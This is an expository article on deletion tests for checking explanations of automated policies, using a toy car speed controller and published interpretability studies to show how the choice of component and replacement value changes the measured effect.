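# Deletion tests for explanations of a policy: removing the most active component and measuring how much the action changes

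## What the test does and what it is meant to show

A deletion test checks an explanation of an automated decision. Someone explains an action by naming one part of the system, or one part of what the system observed, as the main cause. A tester removes that part, runs the system again on the same observation and measures how much the action changes. Researchers commonly treat a large change as evidence that the explanation is correct.

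A policy is a function that takes what an agent observes and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. It may steer a car, move a robot arm or play a video game. Many policies are deep neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward, and nobody can tell from the weights of such a network why it chose a particular action, such as braking. An explanation therefore describes the policy in units that a person can understand, called components. A component can be a rule, a concept such as "pedestrian ahead", a feature inside the network, an object in the scene or a region of the image. Its activity is how strongly it is on in a given state, meaning the situation the policy faces at one moment.

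A toy policy makes this concrete. Take a speed controller for a car, with three rules. Each rule has an activity between 0 and 1 and recommends an acceleration, and the controller outputs the sum of the recommendations weighted by the activities. In one particular state the numbers are these:

| Rule | Activity | Recommended acceleration (m/s²) | Activity × recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The car ahead is close: brake | 0.6 | −2.0 | −1.20 |
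| 2. The gap is shrinking: brake | 0.3 | −1.8 | −0.54 |
| 3. The speed is below the limit: accelerate | 0.1 | +1.0 | +0.10 |
| Action | | | −1.64 |

The car brakes at 1.64 m/s². Rule 1 is the most active of the three rules, so the obvious explanation is that the car brakes because the one ahead is close.

### The test as a formula

Write $\pi(s)$ for the policy's action in state $s$ and $a_k(s)$ for the activity of component $k$ in that state. The component to delete is the most active one,

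$$k^*(s) = \arg\max_k a_k(s),$$

and $\pi_{-k}(s)$ is the action that the policy gives in the same state once component $k$ is gone. The deletion effect is the distance between the two actions:

$$D(s) = d\big(\pi(s),\, \pi_{-k^*(s)}(s)\big), \qquad \bar{D} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} D(s).$$

The average $\bar{D}$ runs over a set $S$ of test states. The component $k^*$ depends on the state. With a car close ahead it is rule 1, and on an empty road it would probably be rule 3, so the average mixes deletions of different components.

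The distance $d$ depends on what an action is. For the speed controller, it is the absolute difference between two accelerations. For actions with several dimensions, Euclidean distance is a natural choice. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) studies how to remove one user's corrections from a robot's policy, not how to explain the policy, but it also compares actions this way, feeding two policies the same 1,000 states and averaging the Euclidean distance between their actions.

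The simplest way to delete rule 1 is to set its activity to zero and leave everything else alone. The action becomes −0.54 + 0.10 = −0.44, so $D(s)$ = 1.20 m/s². The car still brakes, but much more gently. (Other replacement values give other numbers.)

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The test is meant to show whether an explanation is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A passenger would accept "the car ahead is close" whether or not rule 1 had any part in the braking. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with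 a plausible but unfaithful explanation, which they think may be the worst case.

An explanation can also be accurate and still disagree with human judgement. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of a medical image. An explanation that highlights the background looks wrong when compared with a radiologist's outline of the tumour, but it accurately describes what the classifier does. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) makes the same point with a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, an explanation that correctly includes the road will score worse against a human-drawn box around the car.

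Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because an explanation can help people without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting shows nothing about how the model reached its answers.

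A deletion test needs only the policy's own outputs, and it provides evidence from an intervention rather than from observation alone. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on policies that write out their reasoning before they act, distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which an observer can assess from recorded traces, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires evidence from interventions on the intermediate steps.

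The test measures faithfulness only indirectly. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that there is generally no known correct explanation to compare with, so every metric is a proxy. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and recommends treating removal tests as specific diagnostics to consider alongside other properties of an explanation.

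### Two meanings of fidelity

Many papers use "fidelity" where others use "faithfulness", and the word has a further meaning that causes real confusion. Some explanations are themselves small policies: a decision tree or a list of rules that someone fits to imitate the original. For these, fidelity usually means agreement. *ReShap* (2026), a method for interpretable reinforcement learning, defines it as the share of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action:

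$$F = \frac{\#\{s \in S : \hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\}}{|S|}.$$

In this measure, which involves no deletion, $\hat{\pi}$ is the copy, the numerator counts the test states in which the two actions match, and $|S|$ is the number of test states.

High agreement is weak evidence about how the original works. A lookup table that stored −1.64 for the state above, and the right number for every other state, would agree with the speed controller everywhere but contain no rules. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the agreement measure to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which the lookup table violates.

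There is some experimental evidence that the gap occurs in practice. *J-Miner* (2026) recovers compact rules from language models fine-tuned as text classifiers. Across six tasks, one version of it agreed with the original classifier on 91.1% of verdicts. Adding the classifier's verdicts to the training signal raised agreement to 93.3%, but the score for recovering the classifier's intermediate evidence fell from 0.686 to 0.655, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both changes are small, but they go in opposite directions.

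*J-Miner* also reports a test much closer to a deletion test, separate from its agreement score. The test selects the active variable that contributes most to the rule's output, edits the text in a direction fixed beforehand, and checks how the original classifier responds. Since one edit can alter several variables at once, *J-Miner* treats the result as evidence that the selected variable is relevant to behaviour, not as a measure of its isolated effect.

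The explanation can come from a copy fitted to the policy, but the deletion then has to be made in the original policy, because deleting a rule from the copy shows only how the copy works.

### From a large change to a faithful explanation

The reasoning behind the test has two premises:

1. If the explanation is faithful, then $k^*$ drives the action in state $s$.
2. If $k^*$ drives the action in state $s$, then removing $k^*$ changes the action.

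Together they imply that $D(s)$ will be large if the explanation is faithful. The intuition, as Petsiuk and colleagues put it, is that "the removal of the 'cause' will force the base model to change its ...".

The tester then finds a large $D(s)$ and concludes that the explanation is faithful. This inference is not deductively valid because it affirms the consequent. Even if a faithful explanation implies a large $D(s)$, the action can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to the explanation, for instance because the deletion left the network with an input unlike anything in its training.

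Madsen and colleagues first say that if words are truly important, masking them should hurt the model's performance more than masking random words does. A few pages later, they treat faithfulness as shown if and only if performance falls below the random level. The first claim supports the "only if" but not the "if", which is an extra assumption.

A large change can still be evidence that an explanation is faithful, but its strength depends on how often unfaithful explanations also produce large changes. Suppose a tester starts with a 50% probability that the explanation is faithful, and 90% of faithful explanations produce a large change. If only 30% of unfaithful ones do, a large change raises that probability to 75%. If the policy is so brittle that 85% of unfaithful ones do, the probability rises only to about 51%, so the test tells the tester almost nothing. (The percentages are invented;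 nobody knows them for a real policy.) A value of $D(s)$ therefore means little without a comparison. Madsen and colleagues compare it with the effect of removing random words. Lago and colleagues describe a version in which removing the most important feature should change the output more than removing any other.

The inference from a small change is logically sounder, because a small $D(s)$ refutes the explanation if both premises hold. But removing a component that drives the action may not change the action, since another component may compensate for the missing one. Jacovi and Goldberg identify, but decline to endorse, the assumption needed here, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. The speed controller satisfies this assumption by construction. It is a plain sum, so zeroing a rule shifts the action by exactly that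 rule's contribution, and deleting rules 1, 2 and 3 in turn gives effects of 1.20, 0.54 and 0.10. A deep network is not guaranteed to satisfy this assumption.

### How the test reached policies

The method comes from image classification. Bach and colleagues had tested explanations by flipping individual pixels in black-and-white images, and Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs. Their explanations were heatmaps, which score each part of an image by its relevance to the classification. They overwrote small 9 × 9 pixel regions with random values, most relevant first, and recorded how far the classifier's score $f$ had fallen after each step. Their summary measure averages the fall over $L$ steps and over all images:

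$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ regions have gone and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections, destroyed 100 regions per image (15.7% of its area), and ran the same procedure with the regions in random order. The random order earned its place. On one of the collections, heatmaps from a standard gradient-based method did worse than chance. The procedure later went by the name of pixel-flipping, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of the field, presents it as a practical test for a single example or a whole dataset.

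In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues used the procedure to define the deletion curve, which plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. They took a small area under the curve, which means the probability falls quickly, as the mark of a good explanation. They paired it with an insertion curve, which plots the probability as pixels are added back.

Tests on text had been developing in parallel. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work from 2016 that already erased the supposedly most relevant parts of the input. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built on such tests and applied them to rationales, the snippets of a text that supposedly support a model's output. Their comprehensiveness score is the model's probability for its predicted class on the full text minus its probability for the same class with the rationale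 removed. This is $D(s)$ for a classifier, except that the score keeps its sign. They interpret the score more modestly than most, saying that a high score implies that the rationale influenced the prediction. They also say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

With agents, deletion first served to produce explanations, not to test them. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, asked how much the policy changes when one removes the information around a given point on the screen. They blurred a small patch and computed

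$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2,$$

where $I$ and $I'$ are the original and blurred inputs and $\pi_u$ is the list of raw scores that the network later converts into action probabilities. Repeating this across the screen gives a map of what the policy depends on. The maps could be surprising. In one typical situation in Pong, with the ball on its way to the agent's paddle, the policy depended on the paddle and hardly at all on the ball, which Greydanus and colleagues put down to an opponent so predictable that the agent had little need to track it.

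Testing such maps by deletion is circular, because the maps are themselves made by perturbing the input. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran what they believed to be the first computational comparison of how faithful different maps are for agents of this kind, using four Atari games. They left out deletion because it was too similar to how the maps are made, and used insertion instead. They also met a problem that does not arise with classifiers. The outputs of many game-playing networks encode how good the current situation is as well as how good each action is, so a change in the output need not mean a change in the preference between actions.

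Deletion has nevertheless since become routine for agents. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) reports that researchers commonly remove the features or moments that an explanation marks as critical and treat a larger loss of performance as higher fidelity. This loss differs from $D(s)$ because an action can change without reducing performance. The test most similar to $D(s)$ is again one for image classifiers. *Beyond Patches* (2025) calls it concept deletion and treats a larger drop in the classifier's confidence as higher faithfulness. The paper notes that earlier work removed only the most important concept, and it instead removes the several most activated concepts in turn. In the speed controller, rule 1 is both the most important and the most activated component, but the two criteria can select different components.

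## Choosing the component to delete

If an explanation names one component, the tester deletes it. Many explanations instead list several components with scores, and "the most active" can then mean at least five things.

After a small change to the speed controller, which rule is most active depends on which of these meanings is used. The activities stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the recommended accelerations become −0.1, −3.0 and +1.0 m/s². The action is now −0.06 − 0.90 + 0.10 = −0.86 m/s². If the car also spends most of its time on an empty road, rule 3 has the highest activity on average.

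| Criterion | Quantity | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity in this state | $a_k(s)$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Rule 1 |
| Average activity | $\bar{a}_k$ | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | Rule 3 |
| Size of contribution | $\lvert a_k r_k \rvert$ | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Rule 2 |
| Size of gradient × activity | $\lvert a_k\, \partial\pi / \partial a_k \rvert$ | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Rule 2 |
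| Measured effect | $D_k(s)$ | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Rule 2 |

For rule $k$, $r_k$ is the recommendation and $D_k(s)$ is the deletion effect. Rule 1 is the most active but has the smallest effect of the three. Without it, the car brakes at 0.80 m/s² instead of 0.86 m/s². Without rule 2, the car stops braking and accelerates slightly, at 0.04 m/s². Selecting by average activity gives an even worse explanation, "the speed is below the limit: accelerate", for a car that is braking.

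The table shows the size of each contribution but not its sign. Rule 3 has a larger contribution than rule 1, but it reduces braking, so deleting it makes the car brake harder. A tester looking for the cause of the braking should rank only the contributions that increase braking.

### Activity and contribution

Activity depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If we measure rule 2's activity on a scale from 0 to 10 and divide its recommendation by ten, its activity becomes 3 and its recommendation −0.3. It still contributes −0.90 and the car behaves exactly as before, but rule 2 is now the most active rule. The features inside a neural network also lack a common scale, so a ranking by raw activity partly reflects how training happened to set the scales.

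Two components can be almost equally active and still contribute different amounts to the choice of action. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) gives activations and output weights for neurons in a network that plays blackjack. One neuron responds to player totals of 17 to 21 and had an activation of 2.044 when the player held 20. Another responds to totals of 6 to 10 and had an activation of 2.042 when the player held 6. Multiplying each activation by the neuron's output weights gives its contribution. The first neuron raised the value of sticking, relative to hitting, by 0.44, and the second lowered it by 0.94.

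Jiang and colleagues select neurons by output weight, but a neuron with a large weight contributes nothing in a state where it is off. Their test also changes the hand instead of deleting the neuron. When they changed the total from 20 to 14, the high-total neuron switched off and the network hit instead of sticking, but a new total can change many other neurons too.

Collecting more recordings of activity does not necessarily help. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that recorded activations and outputs do not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention such as a deletion. In the speed controller, for example, rule 1 is exactly twice as active as rule 2 in every recorded state. Consider a second controller with the same activities, but whose rules 1 and 2 recommend −1.6 and 0 instead of −0.1 and −3.0. Both controllers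 give the same action in every recorded state, because 2 × (−0.1) − 3.0 and 2 × (−1.6) + 0 both equal −3.2, so no statistic of the recordings can distinguish them. Yet deleting rule 1 shifts the action by 0.06 in the original controller and by 0.96 in the second.

Guo and colleagues studied features that a sparse autoencoder finds in language models. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are on at once. In one example, which they picked after seeing their overall results, Gemma 2 completes a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey. Deleting the feature that a method based on statistical association ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although it altered the activations only a quarter as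 much.

### Gradients as a forecast of the effect

In a plain sum, contribution is easy to define. In a deep network, a component acts on the output through later layers, and the usual substitute is the gradient multiplied by the activity. For an action that is a single number, and a deletion that sets the activity to zero,

$$\pi(s) - \pi_{-k}(s) \approx a_k(s)\, \frac{\partial \pi(s)}{\partial a_k}.$$

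The gradient measures how fast the action changes as the activity changes slightly, and the formula assumes that this rate stays the same as the activity falls to zero. Using the formula saves computation because one backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives the predicted effects for all components, while measuring the actual effects takes a separate run for each component.

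The forecast fails where the policy is not close to linear. If the car has a comfort limit, for example, it never brakes harder than 0.50 m/s². The rules still add up to −0.86, but the limit reduces the braking to −0.50. A slight change in any rule's activity then doesn't change the action, so gradient times activity is zero for all three rules. But deleting rule 2 still moves the action from −0.50 to +0.04.

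The gradient's forecast can be quite good in practice. Guo and colleagues tested it on four language models, and among deletions that had any effect, it gave the right direction in 91–97% of cases. A forecast from a linear regression of the output on the feature's activity was right in only 17–35%. The regression did worse than chance partly because a forecast of zero counted as wrong and because it used only the activity at the last position in the text, where many of the features were never on. The gradient was less accurate for large interventions. When Guo and colleagues raised features to five times their highest observed activity, the response per unit differed from the gradient by more than half for most features.

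### Frequent use and large effect

Average activity is easiest to interpret when exactly one component is on in each state, because the average is then the share of states in which that component is on. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, compares this share with the effect of removal in a policy that plays Go on a 7×7 board. Pravetz first trained an ordinary agent, whose network turns each position into a list of 128 numbers, and grouped these lists into 64 clusters. Each cluster is a numbered concept. Pravetz then trained a new policy that receives only the concept's number and returns one of 50 actions (49 board points and a pass).

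To test whether the concepts affect the choice of action, Pravetz took 500 states and replaced the concept in each with five others in turn. The action changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 overrides. The median change rate per state was 80%, but the standard deviation across states was 31 percentage points, and in some states the concept made little difference.

Pravetz concludes that concepts directly drive behaviour rather than merely correlate with it. This was hardly in doubt for the new policy, which chooses its move from the concept's number alone. The 69.4% measures how often two concepts lead to different moves. It applies only to the new policy, because the test did not include the original agent, which uses all 128 numbers.

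*Prism* reports a p-value of 8.6 × 10⁻⁸⁶ and describes it as a binomial test of the hypothesis that concepts have no effect on the action, but that is probably not what was tested. If concepts had no effect, a policy that always plays its top-rated move would never change its action, so a single change would refute the hypothesis. The p-value does match a test against a 50% rate of change, in which about 1,734 changes in 2,500 overrides give 8.6 × 10⁻⁸⁶. If Pravetz computed it that way, the test shows instead that more than half of overrides change the action.

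A separate experiment removed one concept at a time by having the policy play a random legal move whenever that concept came up. Pravetz counted wins over 500 games against GnuGo, a standard Go program. With all its concepts, the policy won every game.

| Concept | Share of states | Win rate without it | Drop (points) | Drop per 1% of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 9.4 | 0.3 |
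| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 48.2 | 3.1 |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% | 7.2 | 1.6 |

Deleting any one of the other 60 concepts loses less than 5 points. A tester who chose by average activity would delete C47, the most used concept, and lose 9.4 points. C16 is used less than half as often, but deleting it loses five times as many points, or about eleven times as many relative to use.

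This is good evidence that how much a policy uses a component doesn't reliably predict the effect of deleting it, but some of the paper's other interpretations are less well supported. Deleting C16 lowers the win rate to 51.8%, almost exactly halfway between the 100% baseline and the 3.5% won by the paper's random agent, yet *Prism* describes this as near the level of a random agent. The paper also reports that removing three of the concepts improved the win rate, which is impossible from a baseline of 100%. GnuGo may also be too easy to beat on such a small board, since another of Pravetz's agents won 98% of its games even though its network assigned every position to the same concept.

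The experiment replaces the concept's output with a random move and leaves the rest of the computation alone, so it tests how much better the concept's moves are than random ones. C47 might represent positions that are already won, where almost any legal move is good enough. Its drop could then be small even if the concept determines every move the policy makes in those positions.

A similar mismatch appears in a model of human decisions. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) predicts how often people choose each of two lotteries, using a weighted mixture of twelve simple rules. For the ten rules that don't always choose the same side, Seror compares average weight with the rise in prediction error after removing the rule and refitting the other weights. A rule that compares the second most striking pair of outcomes ranks sixth by weight (3.9%), but removing it raises the error the most (5.3%).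 A rule based on regret ranks second by weight (7.2%), but removing it raises the error by only 1.2%. Because the weights are refitted, these error increases measure how well the remaining rules can replace the missing one, which is not the same as $D(s)$.

Seror's ranking by removal effect was much less stable than the ranking by weight, though. Across 50 random splits of the data, the average rank correlation between splits was 0.44 for removal effect and 0.93 for weight. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) also find that average activation is a poor guide to effect in one robot policy.

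The components may also be unstable. When Pravetz repeated the clustering with other random seeds, the results agreed at only 0.21 on an index where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means chance agreement. A second measure was more favourable, at 0.59, and Pravetz takes it as a sign of shared underlying structure. Still, another run might contain no close equivalent of C16. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related problem in language models. Features selected for their large deletion effect often depend on the training seed, because they reconstruct a single dominant direction in the activations.

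### Why choosing by measured effect is circular

Despite that instability, it is tempting to measure the effect of every component and name the largest. This correctly identifies the single deletion that changes the action most. The trouble starts when the tester presents the same deletion as a test of the explanation. If

$$k^*(s) = \arg\max_k D_k(s), \qquad \text{then} \qquad D_{k^*}(s) = \max_k D_k(s),$$

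and no other component could have scored higher. The result would look just as good for a policy with random weights, since some component always has the largest effect. (The largest of many noisy measurements also tends to be an overestimate.) The 48.2 points for C16 are open to this objection. They are a finding about the policy, but Pravetz identified C16 as critical from that very drop, so the drop cannot also confirm the choice.

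In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) prove that an explanation that scores each word by the measured effect of removing it is optimal, by construction, on two deletion metrics. The first metric is whether removing the top-ranked word flips a classifier's decision. The second is the rank correlation between the explanation's scores and the measured effects of removing each word.

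They suggest that anyone who accepts a metric as a measure of quality could search directly for the explanation that maximises it. The explanations they found this way also did well, on average, on several other metrics. But the best explanation for a single deletion may not be the best for a series of deletions. On sentences from film reviews, removing words in order of their individual effects lowered the classifier's score by 0.509 on average over the whole sequence. Removing them in the order given by LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around each sentence, lowered it by 0.682, and removing them in random order lowered it by 0.218.

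*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) uses deletion as a step in building the explanation. Kim and Canny trained a network to steer from camera images. The network gives each part of the image an attention weight, which is a kind of activity. They grouped the highly weighted areas into regions, masked the regions one at a time by setting their pixels to zero, and discarded those that had no effect on the steering. These made up 62% and 58% of the regions on two sets of driving video, and included trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand.

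Most of the attended regions failed a deletion test, which is strong evidence against treating attention as a measure of influence. Removing them made the attention map more accurate, but masking the remaining regions again in the same frames would prove nothing, because they were kept because masking them had an effect. It is also somewhat unclear what counted as an effect. Kim and Canny sometimes describe a change in the network's output and sometimes a loss of accuracy, and masking a region can change the steering without making it less accurate.

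The simplest remedy is to choose the component in some states and test it in others. Guo and colleagues did this with up to ten features per task. In every combination of model and task, the sets they selected by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than the sets they selected by correlation. Testing on new states is a real test because it can fail, but a large effect there mainly shows that the effect carries over. It doesn't test whether the component stands for "the gap is shrinking", if the explanation also claims that.

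A tester can also compare the result with what the selection procedure would find by chance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a "selection-matched null", which repeats the entire selection under the assumption that the labels within each pair are interchangeable. A result that stands out from this null is unlikely to be due to the search alone, but other components or a smaller set might also work.

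Choosing components by activity raises a different concern, that deleting anything highly active might disturb the network. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) addresses this by comparing each language-model feature under test with five random features of similar activation, deleted at the same positions in the text. Deleting the tested features did more damage than deleting their controls, even in the quarter of cases with the lowest activation. The difference grew with activation, so activity mattered but could not account for the whole effect.

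## Removing the component

Each layer of a neural network takes a fixed-length list of numbers, and no number in it can mean "missing". To delete a component, the tester has to replace its value with another, and the result depends on the replacement.

In the original speed controller, rules 1, 2 and 3 have activities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and recommend −2.0, −1.8 and +1.0 m/s², which gives an action of −1.64 m/s². Here are four ways to delete rule 1:

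| What replaces rule 1's contribution of −1.20 | Question | New action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What would the car do if rule 1 were off? | −0.44 | 1.20 |
| Its average over many states, here −0.5 | How much does it matter that rule 1 contributes more than usual? | −0.94 | 0.70 |
| Its value in another state, here −2.0 | How much does it matter that rule 1 has this state's value and not the other's? | −2.44 | 0.80 |
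| Nothing, with the other two weights scaled up to sum to 1 | What would the other two rules do alone? | −1.10 | 0.54 |

Each of the four effects is the correct answer to a different question. In the third row, even the direction of the effect is different. The car brakes harder after rule 1 is deleted, although rule 1 is a braking rule, because the other state was more urgent.

### Zero, the average and borrowed values

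Zero is a good choice when it means "off", as it does for a rule in this controller. Elsewhere, zero can be an extreme value. If a number inside a network stays between 4 and 6 in every state, setting it to zero moves it far outside its normal range. In an image, zero usually means black, and a policy may well brake for a black rectangle on the road.

Replacing a component with its average removes what is particular to the current state but keeps the component's usual influence. Suppose rule 1 contributed −1.20 in every state. Zeroing it would shift the action by 1.20, but replacing it with its average would change nothing. Such a rule makes the car brake harder everywhere, so it can't explain why the car brakes here and not elsewhere. An explanation of one action usually concerns what is special about that state, which is a reason to prefer the average to zero.

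An average also depends on which states it includes. If rule 1 contributes −0.2 on average on motorways and −0.9 in city traffic, the same deletion has an effect of 1.00 with the motorway average and 0.30 with the city average.

The average may be a value that the component never has. Suppose the −0.5 in the table comes from recordings in which rule 1 contributed nothing in three-quarters of the states and −2.0 in the rest. A tester can instead borrow the value from each recorded state in turn. The effect is then 1.20 for three-quarters of the states and 0.80 for the rest, or 1.10 on average, compared with 0.70 when the average contribution is used. When the contributions are simply added, borrowing never gives a smaller mean effect than using the average. Each borrowed value did occur in a recording, but it may be impossible in combination with the rest of the current state. For example,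 rule 1 could end up fully active, as in an emergency, while rule 3 still recommends speeding up.

### The smallest change that switches a concept off

A concept inside a network is often spread over many numbers. Write $h$ for the list of numbers in a layer and $v$ for the concept's weights on them, so that the concept's activity is $v^\top h$. Setting the whole layer to zero would switch this concept off, but it would switch off everything else too. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, instead look for the nearest list $h'$ in which the concept's activity is zero:

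$$\min_{h'} \lVert h' - h \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top h' = 0.$$

The standard method for a minimum under a constraint is to add the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative to zero:

$$2(h' - h) + \lambda v = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h' = h - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} v.$$

The best change is therefore a step along $v$. Putting this $h'$ into the constraint gives the length of the step:

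$$v^\top h - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\, v^\top v = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h' = h - \frac{v^\top h}{v^\top v}\, v.$$

With $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, the activity is 3 and $v^\top v$ is 2, so the formula subtracts 1.5 from both entries of $h$ and gives $h' = (0.5, -0.5)$. If $v$ has a single non-zero entry, meaning that the concept is one neuron, the formula sets that neuron to zero.

Many concepts have a threshold set by $b$ and are off below it, with activity $\max(0, v^\top h + b)$. If the concept is already off, no change is needed. Otherwise $v^\top h + b$ replaces $v^\top h$ in the numerator, and the step stops as soon as the activity reaches zero. In the example with $b = -1$, the activity is 2 and the new list is $(1, 0)$.

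Even the smallest change can disturb other concepts. In the version without a threshold, a second concept that depends only on the second number falls from 1 to −0.5. This happens whenever two concepts' weights overlap, so some edits are designed to preserve the rest of the hidden state. The step also gets larger as the concept becomes more active.

Li and colleagues compared this deletion with a tiny change along $v$, and combined both with several measures of the change in output. They tested 100 concepts from each of two methods, all taken from the small language model Pythia-70M. The faithfulness scores had an average rank correlation of only about 0.5, so a concept that scores well under one procedure may have a mediocre score under another. Scores that shared a perturbation or an output measure agreed more closely.

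### Filling in an image

If an explanation names an object, we can ask what the policy would do if the object weren't there. In-filling is an attempt to find out by using a generative model to replace the object with something plausible, such as empty road in place of the car ahead.

However, the generator may restore the evidence that was removed. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation highlights the snow. When the tester removes it, the generator fills the gap with snow again because the rest of the image suggests a dog outdoors in winter. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the correct explanation fails the test. If the tester removes the dog instead, the generator adds even more snow. In a traffic scene, a generator may replace a car removed from a queue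 with another car.

Picard and colleagues also show two very different masks, one random and one clearly structured, that led to nearly the same reconstruction. The two explanations would get similar scores because the generator had filled in what each mask had removed.

A generator can also distort the input and so change the output, even when nothing is deleted. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, tested six systems that score how abnormal events in surveillance footage are. They described each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, deleted parts of the graph and used a diffusion model to regenerate the video's features from the rest. They compared the result with a version regenerated from the full graph, not with the original, so that distortion common to both versions wouldn't count as an effect. Deleting the chains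 that lead to outcomes changed the scores of all six systems far more than deleting the same number of random nodes, although the random deletions changed the features about as much.

That is a good control, but the contrast depended on a training choice. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev had trained the numerical summary of the graph to change when those chains disappear, and without that training the two deletions became indistinguishable. When they also trained the generator to make the versions differ, the score changes followed the size of the distortion instead of the content removed. They conclude only that the scores depend on content the graph describes, and don't claim to have removed a concept.

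### Rescaling the remaining rules

Some policies take a weighted average of their rules' outputs, with weights that always sum to 1. Zeroing rule 1's weight leaves weights that sum to 0.4, which the policy would never produce. The alternative is to drop the rule and renormalise, dividing the remaining weights by their sum. The weights 0.3 and 0.1 then become 0.75 and 0.25, and the action is 0.75 × (−1.8) + 0.25 × 1.0 = −1.10.

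There is a simple formula for the effect. Rule $k$ has activity $a_k$ and recommendation $r_k$, and the action $\pi$ is the weighted average of the recommendations. Taking out rule $k$ and dividing by the remaining weight gives

$$\pi_{-k} = \frac{\pi - a_k r_k}{1 - a_k}.$$

Subtracting this from the original action gives

$$\pi - \pi_{-k} = \frac{\pi(1 - a_k) - \pi + a_k r_k}{1 - a_k} = \frac{a_k (r_k - \pi)}{1 - a_k},$$

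and the effect is the absolute value:

$$D_k = \frac{a_k}{1 - a_k}\,\lvert \pi - r_k \rvert.$$

| Rule | Effect of zeroing | Effect after renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 × 0.36 = 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.43 × 0.16 = 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 × 2.64 = 0.29 |

Rules 2 and 3 have swapped places. The first factor grows with the rule's activity, and the second is the distance between what the rule recommends and what the car does. Rule 2 recommends −1.8, which is close to the actual −1.64, so removing it changes the action little. Rule 3 has a third of rule 2's activity, but it recommends accelerating. The effect also equals the rule's activity times the distance between its recommendation and the action the other rules would produce without it, so it measures disagreement as well as activity. A rule with an activity of 0.9 has no effect if the others would produce the same action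 without it.

Graph neural networks involve the same choice. They process data such as molecules, in which edges connect nodes. Each node updates its numbers by combining weighted messages from its neighbours. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two ways to remove an edge. A tester can take the edge out of the graph and let the network recompute the message weights, or set the edge's message to zero and keep the weights unchanged. In the paper's example, a node receives three messages, each with a weight of 1/3. Removing two edges leaves the remaining message with a weight of 1 under the first method and 1/3 under the second.

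Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two removals give identical results if the network adds up its messages with weights that don't depend on which edges exist. They used one such architecture as a control on nine datasets, and the outputs matched to within 0.00001.

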